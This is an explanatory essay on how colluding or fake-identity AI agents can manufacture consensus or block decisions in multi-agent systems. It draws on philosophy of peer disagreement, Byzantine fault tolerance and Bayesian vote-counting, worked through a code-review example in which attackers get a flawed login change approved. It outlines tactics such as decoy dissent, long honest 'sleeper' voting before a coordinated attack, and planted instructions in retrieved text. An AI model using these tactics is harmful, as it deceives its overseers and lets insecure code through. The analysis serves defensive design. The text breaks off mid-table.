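# Manufactured consensus and Byzantine attacks on conciliatory AI agents

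## Disagreement, faulty agents and fake identities

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages while working on a shared task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of it over several turns, carries out plans, and acts through software tools or messages to other agents. Agents in a group often arrive at different answers, so each one needs a policy for handling disagreement, and an attacker who knows the policy can exploit it. Manufactured consensus is apparent agreement that colluding agents or fake identities stage to influence observers. It works against agents that give way to a majority, but a single agent that never gives way can stop a group from correcting a mistake.

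Designers have four broad responses. They can build agents that conciliate, treating disagreement from an equally well-placed agent as a sign of their own error. They can build agents that keep their view until someone gives them a reason to change it. They can borrow rules from fault-tolerant computing that limit how much a few bad agents can affect the result. Or they can count the independent sources behind an opinion rather than the agents repeating it.

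Suppose ten agents review changes to a program's source code. One change rewrites part of the login code and has a flaw that makes the program accept expired login tokens. Each reviewer reads the change, votes to approve or reject it, and gives a reason, then reads what the other nine wrote and votes again. The project accepts a change when seven of the ten approve.

An attacker controls three of the reviewers. The other seven are honest agents, which means that they follow their instructions and report what they believe is true, though they may be mistaken. Four of the honest reviewers notice the flaw and vote to reject, while three miss it and approve. The attacker's three also approve, each with a slightly different explanation of why the token check is unnecessary. That makes six approvals, one short of the number required. But a reviewer that caught the flaw now has six of its nine colleagues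 against it. If it treats such a majority as a sign that it has probably made a mistake, it may switch its vote and provide the seventh approval. Moving a group to the attacker's answer is called capture.

The other attack, blocking, prevents a group from reaching an answer or correcting one, and it needs only one compromised reviewer. Suppose the flawed change has gone in, a failing test has exposed the flaw, and the project requires all ten reviewers to agree before it withdraws an accepted change. Nine vote to withdraw it, but the compromised reviewer votes to keep it in every round, whatever the tests show.

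### Rounds, votes and quorums

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, built a simple version of this kind of exchange. Their agents have to agree on a number between 0 and 50 and have no reason to prefer one number to another. At the start of each round, each agent receives a short written summary of the previous round, with every agent's number and shortened justification, and the receiving agent's own private notes. The language model behind the agent then produces a new number and justification, which the simulator sends to every agent. A separate query asks the model whether to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two thirds of all agents, including malicious ones, vote to stop, or after fifty rounds.

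Code reviewers would send verdicts instead of numbers, but like these agents, they would send a position and a reason for it. Much of the dispute over how agents should handle disagreement is about whether the position or the reason should lead another agent to change its own position.

A quorum is the number of agents that must agree before a decision counts. For ten reviewers, a simple majority means a quorum of six, a two-thirds supermajority means seven, and unanimity means all ten. Lowering the quorum makes capture easier because the attacker needs fewer votes, while raising it makes blocking easier, and under unanimity every member has a veto. A project can also let one lead agent consult the others and decide alone. The outcome then depends on how the lead agent weighs what it hears, and an attacker only has to win over or control that agent.

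### Conciliatory, steadfast and stubborn agents

Philosophers have written about what to do when an equally capable person disagrees. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) gives an example that resembles code review. Two copy-editors with similar track records correct the same article under a strict style guide, which usually allows only one right correction. Both are rested and concentrating, but one counts 76 mistakes and the other 70. At least one of them is wrong, and neither has any independent reason to think the other is the one who erred.

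The two copy-editors are peers, meaning that neither has prior reason to think the other better or worse placed to judge the question. Some philosophers would prefer a stricter definition. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, reserves the word for someone whom one believes to be equally good at evaluating the matter. But in most real disagreements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people have little basis for ranking each other, and the right response is plausibly the same as for known equals. The encyclopedia compares this to body weight. Hardly any two people weigh exactly the same, but if nobody can tell which of them is heavier, practical decisions go just as they would if the weights were equal. Software agents are usually in this position, since a reviewer may know nothing about another reviewer beyond a name and some messages.

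On the conciliatory view, each copy-editor should become much less confident in their own count. The best-known version is the equal weight view, defended by Elga, on which a peer's assessment should count for as much as one's own. If one peer has a confidence of 0.7 that a claim is true and the other 0.3, both should move to 0.5. They compromise on confidence, not on the answer itself. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45 a share. Conciliating means taking both figures about equally seriously, not concluding that the share is $44. Similarly, in the number game, Berdoz and colleagues accept an agreement as valid only if the final number is one that an honest agent started with, so a group that averaged its numbers could fail.

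A conciliatory agent moves its view towards those of disagreeing peers because they disagree. It may also consider their reasons, but disagreement alone is enough to shift its view. With nine peers of equal standing, a reviewer's own reading of the code carries a tenth of the total weight, and each additional peer reduces that share. Elga raises this as an objection to his own view, using an example with 99 peers. The same effect gives attackers a reason to create fake peers.

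Steadfast views hold that a person can sometimes reasonably keep an opinion after learning that a peer rejects it. According to a contributor to the online magazine 3:16 AM, steadfasters and conciliationists differ mostly over whether a person may dismiss a peer's disagreement on the strength of the very reasoning the peer disputes. Conciliationists tend to say no, while steadfasters tend to say yes, at least when the reasoning was good. Many intermediate positions are possible, and Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, orders the full range by how much weight each position gives a peer's opinion relative to one's own, from equal weight to none.

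None of this justifies ignoring evidence. On the right-reasons view, one of the steadfast positions that Elga discusses, the person who read the shared evidence correctly should keep their view and the person who misread it should change theirs. A steadfast agent, then, is one that changes its view for reasons it can assess, not because peers disagree. A steadfast reviewer that has found the token flaw does not change its view because of six approvals, but it might if a message points to the line where another part of the program rejects expired tokens, and the reviewer reads that line and confirms what it does.

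A stubborn agent, which some papers call a committed agent or a zealot, never changes its stated position, whatever it hears. It need not be malicious, since a badly worded instruction could make an honest agent stubborn, but an attacker may also choose stubbornness as a tactic. A steadfast reviewer and a stubborn one vote the same way when they face only a hostile majority. Their votes differ only when someone gives them a good, checkable reason to change position.

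Philosophers ask which of these stances is rational. For AI agents, the stance is also a design choice, because training, a prompt or a protocol can set it. A model rewarded in training for agreeable answers may already be inclined to give way when it joins a group. A prompt can set the stance explicitly. Berdoz and colleagues take a conciliatory approach, telling their honest agents each round to check what most of the others propose and to choose a number that brings agreement closer. One version of their prompt also warns that some agents may be malicious. A protocol can set the stance without relying on the model, for instance by replacing each agent's number with an average of the numbers it receives, or by hiding all votes until every agent has cast one. If all ten reviewers are copies of one model running on one prompt, they probably share a stance, so an attacker who learns how to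 move one of them has learned a good deal about how to move the rest.

### Byzantine agents and sybil identities

Computer scientists came to the problem from the side of faulty machines. In the story that Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, tell, several divisions of the Byzantine army camp outside an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger. Each one observes the enemy and reports an opinion, and together they must settle on one plan, say to attack or to retreat. Some of them are traitors. Loyal generals do what the agreed procedure tells them, while the traitors may do anything they wish, which includes telling one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". A good procedure has to bring all loyal generals to the same plan and has to stop a small number of traitors from saddling them with a bad one. (There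 is a limit to the share of traitors that any such procedure can survive.)

A Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, including lying and coordinating with others. The definition covers malfunction as well as malice; Lamport and colleagues had in mind computer parts that fail by sending conflicting information to different places. Experimenters often study a milder kind of Byzantine agent. For example, Berdoz and colleagues let theirs propose any number and defend it with any argument, but each must send the same message to everyone and none can forge an identity.

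The story differs from the case of the ten reviewers in two ways. First, Lamport and colleagues do not try to define a bad plan. They suggest a majority vote and observe that a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. The honest reviewers were also almost evenly split, four against three, but approving the change was still wrong, because whether the program accepts expired tokens does not depend on the reviewers' opinions. The second difference matters more for conciliatory agents. A loyal general reports what he observed, and the traitors can interfere with the count of these reports without changing the observations behind them. Conciliatory reviewers revise their reports after hearing from the traitors, so a vote taken after the discussion may count every opinion correctly and still produce the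 attacker's answer.

The generals' requirements correspond roughly to the distinction engineers draw between safety and liveness in any system with several interacting parts. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) describe a safety property as stipulating that some "bad thing" does not happen, and a liveness property as stipulating that a "good thing" eventually does. For a group of agents, safety means never settling on a forbidden outcome, and liveness means eventually settling. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since reviewers that never decide are safe and reviewers that approve everything immediately are live. Capture mainly threatens safety and blocking mainly threatens liveness, though this division depends on what happens when the group reaches no decision. In the withdrawal vote, for example, the flawed login code stays in use by default.

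Alpern and Schneider also show that a safety violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone, while a liveness failure has no such point because the good thing could still happen later. Someone watching the reviewers argue in round forty therefore cannot tell from the lack of a verdict whether an attacker is blocking them or they are just slow. Designers usually handle this by setting a deadline, such as the fifty rounds in the number game.

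The generals at least know how many of them there are and who sent each message. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied networks where that assumption fails. He separates an entity, the party that acts, from an identity, the lasting name under which other parties know it. An honest entity presents only one identity, but a faulty one may present many that appear to be separate agents, each called a sybil identity. Many networks give the same job to several remote machines so that no single bad machine can spoil the result, but this precaution fails if those machines are really one machine under several names. Douceur argues that in a large open network such forgeries are practically always possible unless a trusted authority vouches for each identity.

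### Four attackers

The simplest attacker controls one member of the group. It has one vote and whatever trust the other members place in it, and that trust can give it more influence than the vote does. Chu describes a compromised agent in a company's multi-agent system that passes malicious intent to its peers until the whole network is compromised.

Several colluding members have more seats than a lone agent, and they can agree with each other. Their agreement influences the group because it seems to come from separate judgments, so they benefit from varying their reasons, as the three bad reviewers did. The attacker has to corrupt each colluding member, and can't corrupt more members than the group has. Chu counts collusion between agents among the least-studied threats.

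One party with many identities faces no such limit, because it adds new members to the group, while colluders have to take over existing ones. Whether it can do this depends on who admits members. A project that starts all ten reviewers on its own machines faces little risk of this. If it invites outside agents to join the review, ten names might belong to ten parties or to only four.

An outsider with no agent in the group can still plant text where the agents will read it, perhaps in a code comment or on a web page that a reviewer is likely to look up. In one of Chu's examples, an agent retrieves a doctored document during a routine web search, and the document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and affects its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. This kind of attacker is hard to fit into any scheme that assumes a maximum number of Byzantine agents. If the planted text contains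 false information, reviewers that believe the text are still honest by the definition above, so the number of Byzantine agents is zero. If the text contains instructions and a reviewer obeys them, that reviewer has stopped following its own instructions and is Byzantine from then on.

### Honest agents that are wrong together

Agents can agree on a wrong answer without an attacker. Eight honest reviewers might approve the login change because they all read on the same outdated documentation page that another component checks the tokens, or because they are copies of one model and share its blind spot. In either case, the tally would look the same as if eight colluders had staged it, with eight names, one verdict and roughly matching reasons.

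The two cases differ a good deal in ways the tally does not show. The honest eight examined the change and reported their conclusions truthfully. If they see the failing test, they should change their votes unless they are stubborn. Colluders decide on a verdict before reading anything and will find an objection to the test. Unlike an honest mistake, they can also adapt to whatever method the project uses to detect them. A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for the other. Checking that every name belongs to a separate party would expose sybil identities but would not correct the out-of-date page.

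An evidence root is an original piece of evidence from which one or more reports derive. The eight honest approvals derive from one root, the documentation page. Eight staged approvals may derive from no evidence. If eight reviewers had each run their own test and found that the program rejected expired tokens, there would be about eight roots, perhaps fewer if they all used the same testing tool. The vote count would be the same in all three cases.

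## The case for moving towards one's peers

Conciliationists argue that a vote count is evidence, even though it does not show how the voters reached their opinions. Every reasoner makes mistakes, and a mistaken conclusion usually looks as convincing as a correct one to whoever reached it. Checking one's own work is only a partial remedy, because it is easy to make the same mistake twice. A peer who worked through the same material and reached a different answer provides an outside check.

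### Disagreement as evidence of error

The restaurant bill example comes from Christensen (2007), *Epistemology of Disagreement*, which sets up the case so that nothing favours either friend. They have split many bills in their heads and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Tonight neither is especially tired, neither has drunk much more wine than the other, and both feel as sure as they normally do. Christensen compares the friends, whose answers are $43 and $45, to the owners of two watches of the same make and age, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. The owner of the watch showing 4:10 has as much reason to think that it is slow as to think that the other is fast, and the fact that it is their own watch doesn't change this.

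Justin, following an argument by the philosopher Carey, gives numbers for the case of the two copy-editors. Suppose that they agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree in the remaining 10%, with each of them right in half of those disagreements. Before they compare answers, each can expect to be right 85% of the time. If they find that they disagree, each one's confidence should fall to 50%, because each is right in only half of such cases. If they agree, it should rise to 89%. The mere possibility of disagreement should not change their confidence, because a peer might always disagree, so the possibility gives them no new information.

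Christensen argues that even if $43 was correct, the friend who got it should give ground. He gives the case of a doctor who takes a drug that makes 99% of people get dose calculations wrong, and learns this only after working out a patient's dose. The doctor should have a colleague check the dose, even if they belong to the lucky 1%, because they have no way of telling that they do. Similarly, he says that an ordinary diner who sticks to one figure when seventeen expert calculators all arrive at another is being irrational, even if the experts are wrong this time.

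Elga argues that favouring one's own view leads to an absurd result. Two friends who think each other equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is entitled to be 70% confident of being right. After enough disagreements, that friend could conclude, just from comparing their two sets of verdicts, that they have a much better record and are therefore the better judge. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake. A reviewer that rated its colleagues by how often they agreed with it would mark down any colleague that caught its errors, and would trust its own judgment more after every dispute.

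### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

These arguments depend on a rule that philosophers call independence, which limits how an agent may explain a disagreement away. Christensen requires the agent to judge who probably made the mistake without relying on its own reasoning about the disputed question. If its own error then seems as likely as the peer's, it should move towards the peer. A reviewer that has found the token flaw may not dismiss a colleague's approval on the grounds that the change is unsafe, but it may point out that the colleague read only half the file. Lord (2014), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, attacks the conciliatory view but grants that anyone who accepts independence will very plausibly have to accept conciliationism too.

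Independence allows people to dismiss absurd answers. If the friend at the restaurant says each share is $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks the other diner can more or less ignore that answer. The diner has compared it with the total, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently has not. This reason is about how they each worked, so the diner can use it without assuming that their own figure is right. By the same reasoning, a conciliatory reviewer that has run a test on the login code need not give equal weight to colleagues that only read it.

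Elga builds this kind of allowance into the equal weight view itself. After a disagreement, an agent's confidence that it is right should equal the probability it would have given beforehand to being right in a disagreement under those circumstances. If a friend cannot think clearly in hot weather and the day is very hot, the friend's opinion deserves less weight. A conciliatory agent can therefore consider how a peer came to join the group, or whether the peer had time to read the file, provided that it does not judge the peer's reliability by the disputed answer.

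An agent can also consider whether the peer is sincere. In several of his examples, Christensen stipulates that one can rule out that the friend is joking. This condition matters little when friends are splitting a restaurant bill, but a Byzantine agent reports whatever suits its aims, so its disagreement is not evidence that anyone has made a mistake. The philosophical case for moving towards one's peers is strong when they are sincere. How an agent should treat a peer that may be insincere depends on how likely it thinks insincerity is, and the arguments about restaurant bills don't settle that.

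Justin defends a narrower version of independence, in which an agent sets aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. He imagines two colleagues who are peers on common historical knowledge. One has just read a magazine article about the fourteenth-century plague, and the other says the plague never happened. On a strict reading of independence, the first colleague may not use the evidence for the plague to dismiss the second. On Justin's reading, the first colleague may use the article because it goes beyond the common knowledge on which the two are peers. He admits that the boundary is unclear, and asks whether a vividly remembered school lesson would count. A reviewer with access to a design document that its colleagues have not seen would face the same difficulty.

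In defending the conciliatory view, Justin separates the claims specific to disagreement from the more general claim that evidence of one's own unreliability should change one's opinion on the question itself. Philosophers have not settled the general claim, but he argues that if it is true, the conciliatory view likely follows.

Conciliation suits some disputes better than others. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, find it most reasonable when a dispute is short and nobody can gather more evidence, as when two friends disagree over whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover. Two research teams with rival explanations of a rare disease may do better to continue their own lines of work until new evidence settles the matter, because early agreement could entrench a false conclusion. A code review with a deadline is more like the argument about the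 car. If the reviewers have time to run a test, they, like the research teams, have less reason to settle the matter by comparing opinions.

### Multi-agent debate

Engineers have built something similar to conciliation without the philosophy. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer a question separately, read each other's answers, and then revise their own over a few rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) popularised the method and reported more accurate answers than a single copy gave, on arithmetic and factual questions among others. The models it tested are now several generations old.

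A gain of this kind does not show that the agents were right to conciliate, because they exchanged reasons along with answers, and a steadfast agent that recognised a better argument would also have improved. The case for giving weight to the number of peers on each side, whatever their reasons, is based on probability.

### Why numbers count

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, which are equally likely at the start. Each peer has the same probability p of answering correctly, and the peers judge independently. A peer therefore votes yes with probability p if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p if it is no. By Bayes' rule, each yes vote multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1 − p), and each no vote divides them by the same factor.

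If votes are independent, their effects on the odds multiply, so *a* yes votes and *b* no votes give odds of (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power *a* − *b*, where p is the chance that each voter is right. If p is 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, each vote shifts the odds by a factor of 7/3, or about 2.3. Four votes against one leave a margin of three, which gives odds of about 12.7 to 1, or 93% confidence. An agent that is one of the five counts its own verdict once, like everyone else's.

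The odds that the majority is right depend only on its margin, so a 103 to 100 split gives the same odds as a 4 to 1 split. But a split as close as 103 to 100 would be very surprising if each peer were right 70% of the time, so an agent that saw one should doubt the 70% figure.

The same mathematics explains why Elga accepts that the opinions of 99 peers should far outweigh an agent's own. He cites the group reliability effect commonly attributed to Condorcet. If independent voters are each right with probability 0.7, the majority is right 84% of the time in a group of five and 90% in a group of nine. If an agent gets one sum and 99 people it considers equally good at arithmetic all get another, Elga thinks it clear that the agent should become extremely confident in theirs.

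He notes that the effect depends on how independently the peers reached their conclusions. Peers may not be independent if they share evidence or have already conciliated. A reviewer that changes its vote after seeing the first tally has not examined the code again, so a colleague that treats the new vote as fresh evidence is counting the first-round votes twice. An agent in a debate should therefore count the votes from the first round, before anyone has read anyone else's answer.

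### Adding fake votes

If an attacker adds four votes for the wrong answer to the group that split four to one for the right one, the wrong answer leads five to four and the odds are 7 to 3 in its favour. An agent's confidence in the right answer falls from 93% to 30%.

To win the vote, the attacker needs one more fake vote than the honest agents' margin. Here the margin was three, so three fake votes would produce a tie and a fourth would give the attacker a majority. The attacker does not have to outnumber the honest agents, because some of them already vote for the wrong answer by mistake. If a hundred honest peers split 70 to 30, as one would expect with p = 0.7, then 41 fake votes are enough, which is 29% of the enlarged group.

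In the review of the login change, the honest reviewers divide four to three in favour of rejecting it, which gives odds of 7 to 3 that the change is unsafe. Two fake approvals would be enough to reverse the majority. With the attacker's three, the tally is six to four for approving, and the odds that the change is safe are about 5.4 to 1. A reviewer that found the flaw, relying only on its own reading of the code, would end up 84% confident that it had been mistaken. It would have applied the rule correctly while falsely believing that all nine colleagues had reported honestly and independently.

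### When agreement becomes suspicious

A conciliationist can answer that no sensible agent should be certain of that. Suppose that there is a probability c that the k peers who agree are a single controlled bloc, which would have given this same answer whatever the truth. If the answer is right, the agent could hear k votes for it in two ways. Either the peers are honest and all of them got it right, which has probability (1 − c)pᵏ, or they are a bloc, which has probability c. If the answer is wrong, the first possibility becomes k honest mistakes, with probability (1 − c)(1 − p)ᵏ, and the second stays the same. The votes together therefore multiply the odds by

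((1 − c)pᵏ + c) / ((1 − c)(1 − p)ᵏ + c)

The table gives the result for p = 0.7. These figures are also calculated from the formula, not measured in any real group.

| Agreeing votes (k) | Weight if collusion is impossible | Weight if c = 5% | Weight if c = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 4.8 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 69 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 4,800 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

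With a 5% chance of collusion, one vote counts for nearly as much as before, but the combined weight of unanimous votes peaks at three and then falls, so that ten are weaker evidence than one. This is because fallible peers should sometimes disagree. Ten honest peers who are each right 70% of the time will all give the right answer less than 3% of the time, while a controlled bloc is always unanimous. Ten matching votes should therefore raise an agent's estimated probability of facing a bloc from 5% to about 79%, and a bloc's votes carry no information about the question.

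In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in other kinds of evidence. In one example, a laboratory uses a test that errs 30% of the time to determine whether a Roman pot dug up in Britain was made there or in Italy. For one pot in a hundred, the manufacturing process makes the test indicate Britain 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Confidence in a British origin rises over the first five results indicating Britain. Each further such result makes it more likely that the pot is one of the unusual ones, and confidence falls back towards 50%.

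Gunn and colleagues also applied the idea to police line-ups. They used error rates from an experiment with witnesses and assumed an even chance of guilt at the start. If 1% of line-ups are run so badly that nearly every witness picks the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If only one line-up in ten thousand is that bad, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. They also point to a rule in the Talmud under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

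If the test in the pot example still worked slightly on the unusual pots, confidence would drop and then climb again as results accumulated. Votes from honest agents with a shared weakness may have the same effect, since their verdicts still depend partly on the facts. If instead 80% of the unusual pots were British, confidence would settle at 80% rather than 50%. Similarly, if attackers mostly stage agreement on false answers, a very large unanimous group should leave an agent less confident in the answer than it was before anyone voted. The formula above would leave the agent too confident in this case, because it treats a bloc as equally likely to push a true answer or a false one.

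### Estimating the chance of collusion

An agent that allows for collusion can withstand the attack with four fake votes. The honest four-to-one split gives odds of 12.7 to 1. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the four newcomers are a bloc, their votes have a joint weight of 4.8 instead of 30, and the honest answer stays ahead at about 2.6 to 1. Adding more fake identities would not help the attacker, because the joint weight of a unanimous bloc can never exceed 5.0.

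This works only because the agent suspected the newcomers and trusted the original five. If it had the same 5% suspicion of the four honest peers who agreed with each other, the two groups of four would cancel out. The one mistaken honest peer would then leave the odds at 7 to 3 for the wrong answer, the same as if the agent had never considered collusion.

The result also depends heavily on c, the chance the agent assigns to collusion. If c is 1% instead of 5%, the four fake votes weigh 13.7 against 12.7 for the honest side, and the attack narrowly succeeds. Few agents could tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk by watching a single vote. A project that admits only its own agents might be able to justify a low estimate, at least for sybil identities, but one open to outsiders has little basis for any estimate.

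An attacker can also avoid unanimity by having some of its identities dissent. The formula describes a bloc whose members always vote together, so an agent that applied it mechanically would drop its suspicion of ten fake votes as soon as one of them dissented. The remaining nine-to-one split would then count as evidence of about 880 to 1. A more careful agent would consider blocs that include a few decoys, as Gunn and colleagues do in effect when they assume that a faulty process gives the expected result 90% or 95% of the time. The attacker could respond by splitting its ten identities seven to three, as honest peers typically would, but the margin would then be four, so ten identities would have the effect of four. Needing the extra identities matters much less to an attacker with sybil identities than to one that has to corrupt real members.

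Estimating c from past behaviour can reveal, over time, agents that always vote together. But an attacker can let its agents vote honestly for months, disagreeing with each other as often as other agents do, and then have them vote together on the one decision it cares about. The estimate would then be at its lowest just before the attack.

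## The case for standing firm

A steadfast agent does not need to estimate the chance of collusion, because it gives no weight to how many agents are on each side. In the review of the login change, the four honest reviewers that found the flaw would keep rejecting the change, leaving the attacker's side with six approvals, one short of the quorum. If one of the four also pointed to the faulty line, the three honest reviewers that missed it could check it themselves, and the vote might end seven to three against the change.

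### Reading the same evidence

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence on a question can reasonably keep their belief after learning that a peer strongly disagrees. By peers he means people who know the same evidence and arguments and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias.

The condition about shared evidence matters, because Kelly agrees that people should defer to someone who has seen evidence they have not. A reviewer that read only a summary of the login change has good reason to follow one that read the whole file. Kelly gives a similar answer to economists who cite Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem. It shows that people who start from the same probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. Kelly points out that people who start from the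 same probabilities already agree on what any piece of evidence would show, so they can differ only because they have seen different evidence. The theorem therefore does not apply to peers who read the same evidence and draw different conclusions.

Conciliationists argue that peers are in symmetrical positions, so neither may favour their own view. Kelly replies that the positions are symmetrical only until both have assessed the evidence. If one then assesses it correctly and the other does not, that difference bears on whose opinion deserves credit. Someone can think a peer has made a mistake this time without thinking the peer worse in general, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can lose a game.

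The person who misread the evidence can say exactly the same thing, as Kelly accepts. On his view, which of the two is being reasonable usually depends on which conclusion the evidence supports, and working that out may be hard. Conciliationists find this unsatisfying because a person who has made a mistake usually can't tell, as in Christensen's example of the drugged doctor. Kelly's view is also hard for a designer to apply, because an instruction to hold firm if one has read the evidence correctly would leave every reviewer's verdict unchanged, including the verdicts of those that missed the flaw. A designer can't tell only the correct agents to stand firm, but can tell all of them to reread the disputed lines when someone objects.

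Kelly's remarks about consensus bear more directly on fake majorities. He discusses Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that has long divided philosophers into two camps, and imagines several ways the split might end. Someone might find a new argument that wins over one of the camps. A tyrant might wipe out one camp, and the resulting agreement would have no value as evidence. Or everyone who studied the puzzle might happen to find the same familiar argument more convincing. Kelly doubts that a student who knew all the arguments should draw a different conclusion in that unanimous world, because the arguments would be the same as in ours.

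An attacker who stages a majority does much the same as the tyrant, but adds supporters instead of removing opponents. The accidental consensus is a harder case. If each philosopher independently had a better than even chance of being right, their unanimity would be strong evidence, by the same calculation that makes honest votes informative. Kelly's example is convincing only if the philosophers' agreement has nothing to do with which answer is true.

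### When opinions drown out the evidence

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly takes a milder position. He imagines two peers who share a large body of evidence. One is 80% confident in a hypothesis and the other is 20% confident, which is the level the evidence supports. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly allows that the person who read the evidence correctly may have to move a little, but finds it implausible that both must move equally far. He objects that the evidence "gets completely swamped by purely psychological facts" about what the two peers think.

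In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a confidence of 30%, but both peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They compare notes and settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is the reasonable opinion for them to hold, and they would even be unreasonable to be less confident. Kelly thinks reasonable belief can't be so easy to come by. Two reviewers that had both overlooked the token flaw would be in this position, since compromising between their opinions would not make either of them recheck the code.

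He also suspects that evidence sometimes permits more than one reasonable level of confidence. If one peer is 70% confident, another is slightly less confident, and each recognises that the other's view is reasonable, he sees no reason for either to change their confidence. This might apply to reviewers rating how risky a change is, but not to a reviewer deciding whether a program accepts expired tokens.

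Kelly's own proposal, the total evidence view, is that what a person is justified in believing in a disagreement depends on what their total evidence supports. That evidence includes peers' opinions as well as the material everyone has read. Kelly agrees that the opinions should count equally if they are the only evidence. A lead agent that receives ten votes and never sees the code can therefore do little but count them, whereas one that reads the code has other evidence to weigh against the votes.

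The total evidence view is a weaker defence against staged majorities than the 2006 position because its definition sets no limit on how much opinions can count. A long enough list of seemingly independent approvals might still outweigh an agent's own reading of the code.

### Keeping rival lines of inquiry open

Some philosophers defend standing firm because it benefits the group, as Cocchiaro and Trpin do in their example of the rival research teams. A simulation shows when this argument holds.

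*The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, simulates scientists comparing two slot machines, which stand for rival theories. One machine pays out 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, but the scientists do not know this and start with different estimates. In each of 10,000 rounds, every scientist picks a machine, plays it 1,000 times and shares the results with the whole group. They all then update their estimates using the shared results and tell each other the new estimates.

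Steadfast agents ignore these estimates, though they have already learned from everyone's results. One kind of conciliatory agent adopts the average estimate. Another keeps its own estimate but holds it less firmly when others disagree, so later results can shift it more. A group succeeds if all its members end up playing the better machine. Justin and colleagues combined each response to disagreement with several rules for choosing a machine, and ran each combination 1,000 times for every group size from three to twelve.

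When agents always play the machine they currently think better, steadfast groups succeed significantly more often than conciliatory ones. Early bad luck can make the better machine look worse. Conciliatory agents then all switch to the other machine, so the group gets no more results from the better one that could correct the mistake. Steadfast agents usually disagree for longer, so both machines stay in use.

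Steadfast groups lose their advantage if each agent has a 0.5% chance in any round of trying the machine it thinks is worse. Under another rule, agents stay with their current machine until the rival has looked better for a set number of rounds. With a ten-round wait, steadfast groups still do best. With a fifty-round wait, ten-member steadfast groups succeed 95.7% of the time and conciliatory groups 93.1%, and longer waits narrow the gap further.

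These results support continuing to test rival hypotheses more than they support holding on to a confident opinion. A conciliatory reviewer could become less confident that the login change is unsafe and still run the test that would settle it, particularly if the project assigned someone to check each minority claim. The simulated agents report every result honestly, but an attacker that invented test results could mislead a steadfast group too, because steadfast agents trust each other's data even when they ignore each other's opinions.

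Justin and colleagues responded to a simulation by the philosopher Igor Douven, in which steadfast agents quickly got moderately close to the truth, while conciliatory agents took longer but ended up closer. They objected that all of Douven's agents gathered evidence the same way, so his results could not show how the choice of what to investigate affects the outcome.

### One stubborn agent in a group that averages

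Firmness has a more direct use against an attacker. Suppose ten agents each rate the safety of the login change from 0 (certainly unsafe) to 1 (certainly safe), and the correct rating is 0. Nine start at 0, and the tenth is a stubborn agent that stays at 1. In every round, each of the nine replaces its rating with the average of all ten.

After one round the nine honest agents are at 0.1, and after two they are at 0.19. The gap between them and the stubborn agent shrinks by a tenth each round, so after *n* rounds it is 0.9ⁿ. After 22 rounds the nine have moved about 90% of the way to the wrong answer, and they keep moving towards it. Adding honest agents only slows the process. With 99 of them and one stubborn agent, covering 90% of the distance takes about 230 rounds.

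The attacker in this example uses no fake identities and presents no argument. It wins because the others treat its unchanged view as new evidence in every round, which is the double counting Elga warned about. If the agents had averaged their views only once, they would have ended at 0.1.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen described a different rule in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* in 1990. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each agent keeps a fixed weight *a* on its starting view and gives the rest to what the group currently thinks:

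new view = *a* × starting view + (1 − *a*) × current group average

If the nine honest agents follow this rule, the stubborn agent pulls them towards 1 while their starting views pull them back towards 0. They settle where the two pulls balance, at 0.1(1 − *a*) / (0.1 + 0.9*a*). With *a* = 0.1 this is about 0.47, and with *a* = 0.5 it is about 0.09. Anchoring above about 0.09 is enough to keep them nearer to their own answer than to the attacker's.

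When nobody is attacking, anchoring makes a mistaken agent keep more of its error. Suppose instead that all ten agents are honest and follow the rule, with nine starting at the right answer, 0, and one at the wrong answer, 1. The group's average stays at 0.1, and the mistaken agent settles at *a* + 0.1(1 − *a*). It keeps 19% of its error with *a* = 0.1 and 55% with *a* = 0.5. The table, calculated from the model, compares this remaining error with the protection that anchoring gives against an attack. It also includes a case with three stubborn agents, to match the three that the attacker controls in the code review.

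| Weight on starting view (*a*) | Where nine honest agents settle against one stubborn agent | Where seven honest agents settle against three stubborn agents | Error that one mistaken agent keeps in an all-honest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% |
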